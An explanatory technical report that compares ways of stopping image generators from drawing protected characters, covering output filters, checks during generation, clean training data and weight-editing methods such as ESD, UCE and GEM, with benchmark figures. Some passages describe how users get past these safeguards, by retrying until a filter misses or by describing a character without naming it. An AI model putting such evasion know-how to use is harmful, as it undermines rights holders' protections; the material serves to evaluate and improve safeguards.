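The operator can also ask a vision-language model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture shows a protected character. This needs no extra training either, and the question can include exceptions. The model can only recognise characters it learned in training unless the question includes a reference picture. It usually has to compare the new picture with each reference separately, which gets slow for a large catalogue.

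Taniguchi and colleagues compared several of these methods on pictures generated by Z-Image-Turbo, a fast open model, of characters, celebrities and artistic styles. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a picture matching the reference scores higher than an unrelated one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The times run from the start of generation to the filter's result.

| Method | ROC-AUC | Time |
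|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel comparison | 0.417 | 2.1 s |
| DiffSim, a learned similarity measure | 0.706 | 2.2 s |
| LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model | 0.493 | 2.3 s |
| Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model | 0.841 | 2.4 s |
| Embedding comparison after the first step | 0.857 | 0.5 s |

Pixel comparison did worse than guessing, as expected, since characters can appear in any pose. The choice of vision-language model also matters a lot, because LLaVA-NeXT did no better than guessing.

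For characters alone, embedding comparison scored 0.988 on one set of prompts and 0.827 on another. Both scores probably overstate how well it works, because the harmless pictures came from unrelated prompts, and Mario is much easier to tell from a bridge than from another plumber.

### Reading the picture before it is finished

An ordinary output filter checks a picture only after it is finished, so withholding the picture wastes all the computing used to make it. Qwen-Image took about 22 seconds per picture in Taniguchi and colleagues' tests, so withholding 10,000 pictures would waste about 61 hours of computing. A check during generation can stop the process sooner by using the model's prediction to estimate the finished picture.

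The estimate works because of how these models are trained. For a velocity-predicting model, the training program mixes a finished grid x with noise ε:

z = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

The model learns to predict the velocity v = x − ε, where x is the finished grid and ε is the noise. Adding (1 − t)·v to the noisy grid z cancels the noise and leaves x. Suppose one number in the finished grid is 0.8, the noise is −0.4, and the model is a quarter of the way through (t = 0.25). The noisy value is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. The estimate is −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, the original value.

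The estimate is imprecise because many finished pictures could have produced the same noisy grid, and the model predicts something like their average. Early estimates therefore tend to show the layout but not the details. A similar calculation works for a model that predicts noise.

How early the check works depends on the generator. On Z-Image-Turbo, which takes nine steps, the estimate was good enough after the first step. Without the estimate, the filter was still unreliable at step 3. On Qwen-Image, which takes 50 steps, the estimate only became much more useful between steps 20 and 30, so checking at step 25 cut the time to a decision by about half. This saves time only on rejected requests, since accepted images still have to finish generating.

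### Correcting the picture instead of withholding it

Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, use the estimate to steer the generator away from a character. Test-time scaling means spending more computation while the model is in use, in this case only on requests that seem to need it. Their August 2026 system, T2S2, leaves the weights alone and works as follows:

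1. It starts generating normally and estimates the finished picture at each of the first ten steps.
2. It compares the embedding of each estimate with the embedding of the prohibited character's name. A similarity above 0.19 counts as a violation.
3. At the first violation, it adds a small correction to the encoded prompt and adjusts that correction to bring the similarity down.
4. It starts again from the same noise with the corrected prompt, and repeats the process if the character still appears.

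The medium setting allows three rounds with up to three adjustments each, and the high setting allows five of each.

The researchers tested ten characters, including Mickey Mouse, Elsa and Pikachu, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Some prompts named the character, as in "Elsa sits on the chair". Others only described the character, as in "A famous mouse character from an old American animation". GPT-4o mini judged whether each picture showed the character. The last column gives the share of pictures in which it still recognised other characters the system was supposed to leave alone.

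| Control | Prohibited character recognised | Other characters recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| SAFREE, which edits the encoded prompt | 41.0% | 74.5% |
| Prompt rewriting by GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 63.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 0% | 62.8% |
| T2S2, medium | 4.0% | 80.1% |
| T2S2, high | 0% | 79.8% |

Safe Latent Diffusion steers the image away from a concept at each denoising step, much like a negative prompt. It matched T2S2's result of zero but impaired the generation of other characters far more than T2S2 did.

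Sakurai and colleagues give no separate figure for the prompts without names, but the average across both groups was zero, so the high setting must have stopped essentially all of those prompts too. This is encouraging, but the judge was told to answer "no" when uncertain, which favours the control. The system was also given the name of the one character to look for in each test, whereas a real service would have to find out the name or use a long list.

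The longest list the researchers tried had four entries: nudity, Mickey Mouse, Elsa and Picasso's style. Adding the two characters barely affected ordinary pictures, but adding Picasso's style made them clearly worse. Adding a studio's catalogue could also make them worse.

The paper compares T2S2 with weight-editing methods only for blocking nudity, using the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. On one set of prompts designed to get past safety measures, the detector found nudity in 5.4% of pictures with T2S2's high setting and 1.3% with the weight-editing method AdvUnlearn, but AdvUnlearn did more damage to ordinary pictures. It is unknown whether weight editing would also beat T2S2 on characters.

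The time measurements also come from tests on nudity. The median time for prompts designed to produce it rose from 1.9 seconds with the smallest budget to 7.1 seconds with the largest, while ordinary prompts stayed at about 1.8 to 1.9 seconds. A library of characters might trigger more corrections on ordinary prompts, especially those for cartoon mice.

T2S2 can also remove too much. Its correction pushes the picture away from the character but isn't explicitly required to keep the rest of the request, so the result is sometimes an abstract texture or an unrelated object. T2S2 can miss a character who becomes recognisable only after the tenth of the 28 steps.

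### What InGuard catches

*InGuard*, from September 2026, uses the same kind of estimate to decide whether to stop. Its detector reads the compressed grid without first turning it into a picture, and sorts it into one of six classes, one for each of its five characters plus "other". Separate outputs check for pornography and gore.

The detector is necessary because weakening the character in the encoded prompt often isn't enough. Across the five generators and all three kinds of content, that step alone made only 30% to 68% of the unsafe pictures safe. About halfway through generation, the detector's F1 score was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of a similar detector on finished pictures, so checking early reduced accuracy only slightly.

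The detector is meant to let through lookalikes, companions such as Nobita and Patrick Star, and other companies' characters such as Batman. An operator who wants to block a different set of characters would have to retrain it.

The published error rates don't separate copyrighted characters from pornography and gore. *InGuard* gave a safe result for 97.9% to 98.8% of requests, counting refusals as safe, but about half of the requests produced safe pictures without any control. Of the rest, roughly 2% to 4% still produced unsafe pictures with *InGuard*.

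*InGuard* blocked or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for a conventional prompt filter and output filter. The two systems used different rules for when to block, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking during generation. The combined figures also don't show how well *InGuard* catches Elsa or SpongeBob.

### Partial likenesses, obscure characters and permitted uses

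*InGuard*'s figures also depend on counting only very close matches. A picture didn't count as showing the character if a hat was missing or the hairstyle was wrong, so a picture of Elsa with short hair could count as a success even if people would still recognise her.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters that have to follow different rules, has a broader definition that includes fan art with a character's iconic outfit, colours or silhouette. This is safer for a company worried about rights holders, but it makes the filter more likely to block ordinary plumbers and superheroes. *AMCR* is designed to detect partial infringements as well, so strict matching isn't the only option.

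Vision-language models are less likely to recognise obscure characters than famous ones. Reference pictures largely solve this problem if the rights holder supplies them, ideally in several styles. But each added reference increases the chance that a harmless picture will match one. Taniguchi and colleagues tested up to 140 references and found no loss of accuracy, but a large service might need tens of thousands.

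A filter may also recognise the character correctly and still be wrong to withhold the picture. *PolicyShiftGuard* has separate policies for a parody-friendly creative assistant, a stock-photo service, official manufacturing, entertainment news and a cosplay platform. A picture of Spider-Man may be acceptable under one policy but not another. The picture can't show whether the customer has a licence, so the operator has to store that information with the account and pass it to the filter.

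### What a 2% false-alarm rate means

If an output filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures, it will withhold 200 of them for every 10,000 ordinary requests.

Those 200 false alarms probably won't be spread evenly, because pictures of plumbers, cartoon mice and heroes in capes look like protected characters much more often than pictures of bridges or dogs do. If 500 of the 10,000 requests are for generic figures like these and all the false alarms are among them, the filter withholds 40% of those pictures, while the operator still sees an overall rate of 2%.

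People who draw their own characters may have the most trouble. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *The guardrail restrictions are making ChatGPT’s image-generation tools almost useless*, one person complains that the service sometimes refuses to adjust a user's own character design or artwork. This is a single complaint, and the post doesn't show which check caused the refusals.

Users can also get past an output filter by trying again. If a filter misses 5% of Mario pictures and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one picture past it (1 − 0.95²⁰). An operator should therefore limit repeated attempts after a refusal.

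### What companies disclose, and what a refusal reveals

OpenAI and Google confirm that they check finished pictures, but they publish little about how well those checks recognise characters. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* describes checks on prompts, uploaded pictures and output pictures in the company's hosted service. For a later model that anyone can download, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* describes filters for infringing content at input and output. That model's licence requires users to run filters or review the pictures by hand. This gives the company a legal claim against someone who removes the filter, but it doesn't stop them from removing it.

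Outsiders often can't tell whether a hosted service's prompt filter or output filter refused a request, because both can return the same error code. A very quick refusal suggests a prompt filter. If the same prompt sometimes works and sometimes fails, an output filter may be reacting to different pictures, but a language model that judges prompts can be just as inconsistent.

A rights holder who wants to know whether the model can still draw a character needs to know which filter caused a refusal. If an output filter correctly withheld a picture of Mario, the model drew him. A prompt filter's refusal gives no information about the weights, because the model never received the request. The only reliable way to tell which filter acted is to check the operator's logs.

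## Removing a character from the weights

A company can remove a generator's ability to draw Mario by training a new model on data that doesn't show him or by editing the weights of an existing one. Adobe and Getty Images emphasise their choice of training data, but most of the measured results come from editing.

### Training without the character

Adobe says it trains its Firefly generators only on licensed content, such as its Adobe Stock picture library, and works whose copyright has expired. It says it doesn't collect pictures from the web. Getty Images goes further in *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery*, promising customers that its generator's pictures "will not include recognizable characters". In TechTarget's *Creating a clean generative AI data set with Getty Images*, Getty's Andrea Gagliano says the company's training data contains no brands or intellectual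 property products.

Keeping characters out of a stock library depends on what contributors upload and what moderators catch. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bans character names from titles, keywords and the prompts used to make AI-generated submissions. Adobe may still accept editorial photos, illustrations and vector drawings that refer to a character in a relevant context. The policy doesn't specify whether Adobe trains Firefly on these works.

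If the names are banned, a picture of Mario that gets past the moderators probably has a caption with words like "plumber" and "video game" instead of his name. A model trained on enough of these pictures could learn to draw Mario from a description, which is the kind of prompt that name checks miss.

Characters can also get into a model through training images made by other companies' generators. Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) revealed that Adobe had trained Firefly on some of these images. Creative Bloq reported that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated and included Adobe's reply that its moderation screens out recognisable characters. Adobe's September 2026 notice to contributors shows that it was still considering AI-generated submissions for training during the previous year.

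PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Updates and Adobe’s Promises to Creators* (2024) reports that wider audits that year led Adobe to reclassify or remove more than 100,000 items, but it doesn't specify how many of them showed characters.

Hoag and colleagues tested neither Adobe's Firefly nor Getty's generator, so their benchmark can't show whether the training data makes a difference. Even an outside test of Firefly would leave this unclear, because Adobe also has safeguards on prompts and finished pictures.

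### How characters get into clean data

CommonCanvas gives a better idea of what careful licensing can achieve, because anyone can download the model and run it without filters. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes how its developers trained it on about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work under certain conditions. The data set was less than 3% the size of LAION, but human raters found the largest version of the model comparable to Stable Diffusion 2.

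CommonCanvas can still draw famous characters. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) includes recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man that the model generated. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

The likely reason is that a licence for a photo doesn't cover everything in it. A tourist can photograph a street performer dressed as Spider-Man and release the picture under a Creative Commons licence without having any rights to the character. The captions may have made this worse. Most of the pictures had no suitable captions, so the developers had a model write them. A captioning model that recognises Spider-Man can put his name in the caption of the tourist's photo, which links the name to the costume, something the developers would have wanted to avoid.

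Searching captions for a character's name is the easiest way to clean a data set, but it removes some pictures that don't show the character and misses others that do. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) found that, for people and art styles in LAION, only about 60% of the pictures whose captions named a subject showed it. Removing the other 40% does little harm. The pictures that the search misses matter more, such as a Mario birthday cake captioned "Leo turns five".

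To find that cake, a developer has to run an image detector over the whole collection. The detector that Hoag and colleagues used has a recall of about 86%. If the collection contained 100,000 pictures of Mario, a detector with that recall would miss about 14,000 of them.

Verma and colleagues estimated how many pictures a model needs before it can imitate a subject. They took sets of 400 people or art styles, counted the training pictures of each, generated 1,000 new pictures of each, and looked for the count at which the resemblance jumped. For three versions of Stable Diffusion, the jump came between 200 and 600 pictures, far below the 14,000 pictures of the character.

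The experiments didn't include characters, and they compared different people with one another instead of retraining a model with more or fewer pictures of the same person. A character in a fixed costume may well be easier to learn than a face. Still, if the threshold for Mario is anywhere near 600 pictures, removing 86% of his pictures would leave far too many. Encouragingly, a threshold also means that a developer doesn't have to find every picture of a character.

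Outsiders also can't easily check that a company left a character out of the training data. Alkhatib and colleagues cite earlier research on forged training records. A company could produce a log that lists the data behind each change to the weights and omits the disputed pictures, but ends in exactly the same weights as training with them. A rights holder therefore can't rely on such a log as proof.

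### What retraining costs

Cleaning the data helps only if the company then trains a model from scratch. Verma and colleagues estimate that finding the threshold for one subject by experiment would take a series of training runs costing about $10 million in total. A search that halves the range each time needs about 17 runs to cover 100,000 pictures, or roughly $600,000 per run for a model of Stable Diffusion's generation. A larger current model could cost much more.

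A company might retrain its model once, as part of a new release, but it can't retrain every time a studio complains about another character. Retraining may not even be possible, because owners of deployed models often no longer have all of the original training data, as Alkhatib and colleagues note.

Editing a model is far cheaper than retraining it. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) call retraining for each problem "prohibitively costly" and report that the five editing methods they tested took between 30 and 3,000 seconds (50 minutes) per subject.

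### ESD: training the model away from a name

ESD, a method from 2023, fine-tunes the model until the word "Mario" pushes the picture away from Mario. Grebe and colleagues describe the procedure, which goes like this for a single character:

1. Make a copy of the model and freeze it, so that its weights never change.
2. Start drawing a picture from the prompt "Mario" and stop at some step, which gives a partly finished noisy grid.
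3. Run the frozen copy on that grid twice, once with "Mario" as the text and once with an empty text.
4. Calculate a target from the two predictions.
5. Adjust the weights of the other copy so that its own prediction for "Mario" moves closer to the target.
6. Repeat with new grids. Grebe and colleagues used 200 repetitions for characters.

The target in step 4 is:

target = empty − γ × (name − empty)

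*Name* and *empty* are the frozen copy's predictions, and γ sets how far the target moves from *empty*, away from *name*. Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.20 for one number in the grid with empty text and 0.27 with "Mario". With γ = 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13, on the opposite side of the empty prediction from the "Mario" prediction.

A negative prompt does the same arithmetic. If the negative prompt is "Mario" (0.27), the request is empty (0.20) and the guidance scale is 2, the result is 0.27 + 2 × (0.20 − 0.27) = 0.13. ESD in effect trains a negative prompt into the weights, so a user can't turn it off by leaving the field blank.

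The target doesn't specify what the picture should show instead of Mario. It also pushes the model away from everything it draws in response to his name. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose pictures often include a business suit and an American flag. Training on whole predictions doesn't separate Obama from the rest of the picture, so it can also damage the model's ability to draw suits and flags. For Mario, the same might happen to red caps, brick walls and green pipes.

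### Concept ablation: treating the name as a broader term

In concept ablation, also from 2023, the operator chooses a replacement term, such as "a character", and trains the model to respond to "Mario" the way the original model responds to that term.

The program starts drawing a picture from the replacement term and stops partway. It runs the frozen copy on the noisy grid with the replacement term, runs the model it is editing on the same grid with "Mario", and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference:

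‖edited(grid, name) − frozen(grid, replacement)‖²

If the frozen copy predicts 0.22 for "a character", the edited model's prediction for "Mario" has to move from 0.27 to 0.22. After enough repetitions, a user who types "Mario" should get some other character. That is probably better than the odd pictures that can result from only pushing the model away from Mario.

The replacement term should be one that doesn't make the original model draw the character. "Video game plumber" would be a poor replacement for Mario, though it seems like the natural broader term, because the original model draws Mario for it. The edit would therefore train the model to keep drawing him when given his name. An operator should generate a few dozen pictures from the replacement term before the edit and check whether the character appears.

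The original version of concept ablation saved memory by using the model being trained as its own teacher, on the assumption that the model's response to the replacement term would hardly change. Grebe and colleagues instead used a separate frozen copy as the teacher. They tested concept ablation only on nudity and gore, so their comparison doesn't show how well it removes characters.

### UCE: solving for new weights in one step

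ESD and concept ablation train the model in small steps. Unified concept editing (UCE) calculates the new weights directly, without generating any images.

It works on the layers where the text enters the picture. In Stable Diffusion's cross-attention, the model makes each token's key and value by multiplying the token's vector by matrices of weights. If W_old is one of these matrices and c is the vector for "Mario", the picture receives W_old c. UCE looks for a new matrix W that gives a harmless result for "Mario" and the old result for everything on a list of texts to preserve. It minimises:

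Σ‖Wc − v*‖² over erased texts + Σ‖Wc − W_old c‖² over preserved texts

The target v* is usually what the old matrix gives for a replacement term. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution. Differentiating with respect to W and setting the result to zero gives:

Σ(Wc − v*)cᵀ over erased texts + Σ(Wc − W_old c)cᵀ over preserved texts = 0

Collecting the terms with W on one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the new matrix, where E stands for the erased texts and P for the preserved ones:

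W = (Σ_E v*cᵀ + Σ_P W_old ccᵀ) (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the vectors for the texts on the two lists span the whole text-vector space. If they don't, the operator can add a small penalty λ‖W − W_old‖² for changing the matrix. This adds λW_old to the first bracket and λ times the identity matrix to the second, so the inverse then exists.

An example with two dimensions shows what the edit does. Let W_old be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. The name is at (1, 0), and the edit should send it to (0, 0). One preserved text is at (0, 1). The erased text contributes nothing to the first bracket because its target is zero, so that bracket is just the matrix with 0 and 1 on its diagonal. The second bracket is the identity. The solution is therefore:

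W = diag(0, 1)

This matrix sets the first number of any vector to zero and keeps the second. The name (1, 0) becomes (0, 0), as intended, and the preserved text stays at (0, 1). A description of the character at (0.20, 0.98), which has only a little in common with the name, becomes (0, 0.98) and is almost unchanged.

This example is only an illustration. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions or more, and a description of Mario could lie much closer to his name than this one does. A description at (0.80, 0.60) would become (0, 0.60) and lose 40% of its length. Only tests on real models can show which case is typical.

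The algebra does show what the outcome depends on. With one erased text c, no preserved texts and the small penalty, the edit changes the result for any other text x by:

(v* − W_old c) × (c · x) / (‖c‖² + λ)

The change is proportional to c · x, the overlap between the vectors for the two texts. The edit therefore stops a description from producing the character only if the description overlaps strongly with the character's name. It also affects overlapping texts that nobody wanted to change. If the vector for "Luigi" overlaps strongly with the one for "Mario", the edit will damage Luigi too, so names like his belong on the preserved list.

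UCE also depends on how the model is built. FLUX.1-dev has no separate cross-attention layers, so Grebe and colleagues applied the edit to two layers that take in the encoded text. They couldn't apply it to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines the outputs of different text encoders before the corresponding layers.

### Stitch and Son Goku

For characters, Grebe and colleagues compared ESD and UCE with two newer methods, EraseFlow and their own GEM, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

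EraseFlow generates a complete picture from the replacement term and records every noisy grid along the way. It then trains the model to make that sequence likely when the prompt is the character's name. Grebe and colleagues argue that for models like FLUX.1-dev, this training is nearly the same as matching the replacement term's predictions along the sequence, which would make EraseFlow closely related to concept ablation. When they tested this by simplifying EraseFlow step by step, the results on nudity barely changed.

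GEM combines ESD's push with concept ablation's pull. On each grid, it measures how far the edited model's prediction for the name is from the frozen copy's prediction for the replacement term (d_pull) and from the frozen copy's prediction for the name itself (d_push). Training then reduces:

loss = max(0, d_pull − η × d_push)

The setting η controls the strength of the push, and Grebe and colleagues used 2 for characters. The loss is then zero once d_pull is at most twice d_push. If the prediction moves in a straight line from the old one to the replacement, the loss reaches zero after a third of the distance, so GEM doesn't require "Stitch" to behave exactly like "a character". The method trains on only the first five of 28 denoising steps, where the layout forms, and handles all five at once, which makes it fast.

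The researchers erased Stitch and Son Goku from FLUX.1-dev in separate edits. After each edit, they generated 100 pictures of the erased character and, to measure retention, 100 each of Pikachu, Naruto and Snoopy. The retention columns give the share of pictures in which the character was still recognisable, averaged over those three characters.

| Method | Time (min:s) | Stitch recognised | Son Goku recognised | Retention after erasing Stitch | Retention after erasing Son Goku |
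|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| UCE | 0:13 | 0 | 1 | 95.33% | 95.33% |
| GEM | 1:23 | 0 | 1 | 93% | 77% |
| EraseFlow | 7:48 | 8 | 2 | 86% | 67.67% |
| ESD | 13:04 | 0 | 2 | 91.67% | 70.67% |

UCE did best, which surprised the researchers, since it is the simplest method and took 13 seconds. They also gave it no list of texts to preserve. The differences between 0, 1 and 2 pictures are too small to distinguish the methods, and even a count of 0 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The meaningful difference between the methods here is how much they damage other characters.

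That damage can be uneven. After GEM erased Son Goku, Naruto, another spiky-haired anime hero, was recognisable in only 34 of 100 pictures. The average across Naruto, Pikachu and Snoopy was 77%, so the other two must have averaged 98.5%. An operator who had tested only Pikachu and Snoopy would have missed the problem. Grebe and colleagues call for tests with harmless subjects close to the erased one.

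All of these character tests used prompt templates that included the character's name, such as "an illustration of Stitch". The researchers say they didn't test deliberate circumvention. The table therefore shows that the edits break the link between the name and the picture, but not whether describing the character without naming it still produces the picture.

Another of their results gives some reason to worry about UCE in particular. When they erased the text "nudity" and tested prompts containing "naked person", UCE reduced the share of explicit pictures only from 77% to 73%. This fits an edit that acts mainly on texts close to the erased one, although the change of wording may not be the whole explanation, because nudity is a much broader subject than Stitch.

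The detector, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recognised the characters in over 99% of the unedited model's pictures, so it rarely misses a clear likeness. But it was instructed to answer "no" when unsure. An edited model can produce a distorted, half-recognisable Stitch, which the detector would tend to mark as absent.

Editing worked less well on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. ESD left Stitch in 6 of 100 pictures, with average retention of 82.67%, and GEM left him in 2, with average retention of 90%. EraseFlow removed him completely, but it also left Naruto recognisable in only 17 of 100 pictures and Snoopy in 13. The researchers couldn't simply train it for less time, because after 14 rounds the model still drew a recognisable Stitch about 77% of the time, and after 15 it never did. On FLUX.1-dev they had used 100 rounds for Stitch and 30 for Son Goku. An operator should expect to retune such a method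 for every character and model.

For ESD and GEM, Grebe and colleagues trained an adapter instead of retraining all of FLUX.1-dev's 12 billion weights. The adapter is a set of about 7.5 million extra numbers that the program combines with the original weights. If a company publishes the adapter as a separate file next to the original model, a user can leave it out and generate Stitch again. To prevent this, the company has to merge the adapter into the weights and publish only the merged version.

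### Mario in different contexts

Pham and colleagues think erasing a bare name is the wrong approach, because people rarely use a name on its own in a prompt. Their approach adds varied contexts to existing methods. For methods that train the model's predictions, such as ESD, a language model writes 20 sets of prompts, in which each prompt with the character is paired with one that has the replacement instead. For example, the image generator might learn to treat "Mario fighting" as "a character fighting". Both prompts contain the fight, so the training signal concentrates on Mario, the difference between them.

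The method seems to work because of the pairing. In a test on garbage trucks, standard ESD kept 65% of other objects recognisable. Varying the prompts for the erased object without matching partners reduced this to 57%, while the paired version raised it to 78%. All three versions removed the truck from at least 97% of pictures.

UCE needs a different version because it never makes predictions about pictures. Pham and colleagues mix a tiny amount of related terms, such as "plumber" or "character", into the vectors for Mario's name, then add those terms to the list of texts to preserve.

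They tested five methods on Mario with Stable Diffusion, each with and without the added contexts. AP, AGE and ACE are newer methods that, like ESD, retrain the model's predictions. The test had 1,000 pictures at five levels of difficulty. The prompts at four levels included Mario's name, ranging from "A photo of Mario" to scenes with Princess Peach, and those at the fifth described him without naming him. A vision-language model scored how much each picture resembled him, from 0 to 100. It also scored pictures of ten other characters, including Batman, Sonic and Mickey Mouse, to measure how well the model could still draw them.

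| Method | Mario, standard | Mario, with contexts | Others, standard | Others, with contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 16.25 | 13.50 | 72.18 | 73.65 |
| UCE | 21.78 | 26.58 | 94.78 | 94.83 |
| AP | 12.70 | 8.60 | 73.95 | 74.35 |
| AGE | 11.03 | 6.00 | 70.83 | 71.05 |
| ACE | 0.28 | 1.05 | 89.15 | 91.23 |

Adding contexts helped ESD, AP and AGE, and nearly halved AGE's score for Mario. It made UCE worse at removing him and ACE very slightly worse. UCE may have done worse because "plumber" was on the list of terms to preserve. Preserving that word also preserves whatever the model associates with it, which here includes Mario. Pham and colleagues don't test this explanation, but an operator could easily test it by leaving "plumber" off the list.

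ACE did far better than the others at removing Mario, and its retention was second only to UCE's. On these figures, it is the method to try first, at least for Stable Diffusion. Grebe and colleagues left it out of their FLUX.1-dev comparison.

UCE was the best method on Stitch and Son Goku but the worst on Mario. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different generators and one measured a resemblance score while the other measured a share of pictures. The described prompts could also explain much of the gap. If each level had 200 pictures, a model that removed Mario from every named prompt and from none of the described ones would score up to 20, close to UCE's 21.78. The published average combines the levels, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

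### Erasing a whole catalogue

A studio that goes to court will usually want more than one character removed. Time isn't much of an obstacle. On FLUX.1-dev, 250 separate edits would take about 54 minutes with UCE and about 54 hours with ESD.

The damage to everything else is a bigger concern because it can increase as more concepts are erased. Pham and colleagues erased either one object or five, then tested the same set of other objects each time. Going from one erasure to five reduced the share still recognisable from 65% to 47% with standard ESD, but only from 78% to 73% with paired contexts.

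They also erased ten celebrities at once and scored pictures of 15 others. UCE's retention score was 31, compared with 95 when it erased Mario alone, and adding contexts lowered it to 24. ACE scored 77. Part of UCE's drop is probably due to the similarity of faces, which resemble one another more than Batman resembles Sonic, and not to the number of edits. But a studio's catalogue also has groups of similar characters. Neither Pham and colleagues nor Grebe and colleagues tried to erase several characters from one model. An operator who has to remove a catalogue should therefore make all the edits before measuring what the model can still draw.

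## Testing whether an edited model has lost the character

Grebe and colleagues used UCE to erase Stitch from FLUX.1-dev, then made 100 pictures with prompts that named him and found him in none of them. The edit may have removed Stitch's appearance from the weights, so that no prompt can produce him. Or it may only have broken the link between his name and his appearance, so that the model can still draw him when a user describes a small blue alien with huge ears.

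UCE could easily break the link between a character's name and its appearance without removing the appearance from the model. According to Wei and colleagues, it trains about 19 million of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 1.07 billion weights. These are in the layers through which the prompt influences the image, and everything else the model has learned about shapes and colours stays in place. But a description of the character also passes through the edited layers, so the edit may affect that too. To find out whether it does, a tester has to give the model descriptions without the name before and after the edit and compare the results.

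### Names and descriptions compared

Wei and colleagues built their benchmark, EMMA, largely around this comparison and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026. It covers 206 subjects: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 company logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content. For most subjects, some test prompts use the name, some use an alias, and others use a short or long description that ChatGPT wrote without the name. The edited model generates 30 pictures from each prompt, and an automatic classifier checks them for the erased subject.

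The editing methods tested were ESD, UCE, concept ablation, MACE and Forget-Me-Not. MACE changes the cross-attention weights so that the character's name leads to an unrelated subject, and Forget-Me-Not fine-tunes the model to weaken its attention to the character.

When prompts named an everyday object, MACE cut the share of pictures showing it from 94.3% to 1.4%, a 99% reduction. When prompts used a long description instead, the share fell from 76.8% to 29.5%, a 62% reduction. The second drop shows that MACE did more than break the link from the object's name, though a long description could still produce the object.

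The copyright category is closer to the problem of protected characters, but it contains only logos, such as those of Converse, Lexus and McDonald's. Most of the tests also used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is now very old.

Raw success rates are misleading here because an unedited model can also score highly. The model edited with MACE left out the logo in 89.8% of pictures generated from names and 89.5% of those generated from long descriptions, but the unedited model already left it out in 84.2% of pictures from long descriptions. The similar rates for the edited model therefore don't show that the edit works equally well on both kinds of prompt. The problem is even clearer with celebrities, where the unedited model had a 96% success rate on short descriptions.

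A fairer measure is the share of appearances that the edit removes:

cut = (unedited rate − edited rate) / unedited rate

For MACE and named logos, the cut is (42.7 − 10.2) / 42.7 = 76%. The table shows how often the logo appeared with each of the four methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the cut in brackets.

| Method | Name | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 42.7% | 20.0% | 15.8% |
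| Concept ablation | 27.3% (36%) | 19.6% (2%) | 17.6% (none) |
| ESD | 9.9% (77%) | 14.7% (27%) | 10.8% (32%) |
| UCE | 6.4% (85%) | 13.8% (31%) | 11.5% (27%) |
| MACE | 10.2% (76%) | 13.1% (35%) | 10.5% (34%) |

ESD, UCE and MACE removed at least three-quarters of the logos when the prompt named them, but only about a third or less when it described them. After each of these edits, a short description produced the logo more often than the name did.

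Vague descriptions don't seem to explain the low rates. Four native English speakers saw descriptions of ten of the logos and always picked the right brand from five choices. The unedited model was bad at drawing logos from words. A newer generator that follows descriptions better could start from a much higher rate, and these figures don't show how much an edit would lower it.

Part of the drop on prompts that describe the logo may also come from general damage to the model. ESD lowered the rate for randomly chosen other logos from 43.5% to 31.1%, a 29% cut, which is about as large as its cut on descriptions of the target logo. MACE and UCE cut the rate for unrelated logos by only 15% and 12%, so they probably had some effect on the described logo itself. The comparison is rough because the prompts named the unrelated logos instead of describing them.

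With only 30 logos, a few brands could shift these averages a lot. False alarms from the classifier could also make the edits look weaker than they were, especially where the true rates are low. But even if false alarms added five percentage points to every rate, MACE would have cut the true rate by roughly 86% on names and 46% on short descriptions, so the gap would remain.

A tester can measure the edit's effect more clearly by using only descriptions that usually produce the character on the unedited model. If a description of Mario produces him in only one picture out of ten on that model, most of the edited model's pictures would lack him even if the edit had no effect. After choosing the descriptions, the tester should make new pictures from both models with new starting noise, because reusing the pictures that guided the selection would overstate how often the unedited model produces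 him.

### Evidence on characters

In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024; published at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025), the largest test on characters, Moon, Lee and colleagues erased Buzz Lightyear, Homer Simpson, Luigi, Mario, Mickey Mouse, Pikachu, Snoopy, Sonic, SpongeBob and Stitch from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then tested each character with about 10,000 prompts, such as one for Pikachu on its hind legs with a small umbrella. The prompts vary the scene but always name the character, so they test very thoroughly whether the name still produces the character but provide little evidence about whether a description would.

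The table compares their results with those from *Erase but Preserve*, which tested edits on 80 animated characters in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each figure is the share of pictures in which a vision-language model still recognised the erased character.

| Method | 10 characters, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 80 characters, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Concept ablation | 33.0% | 6.0% |
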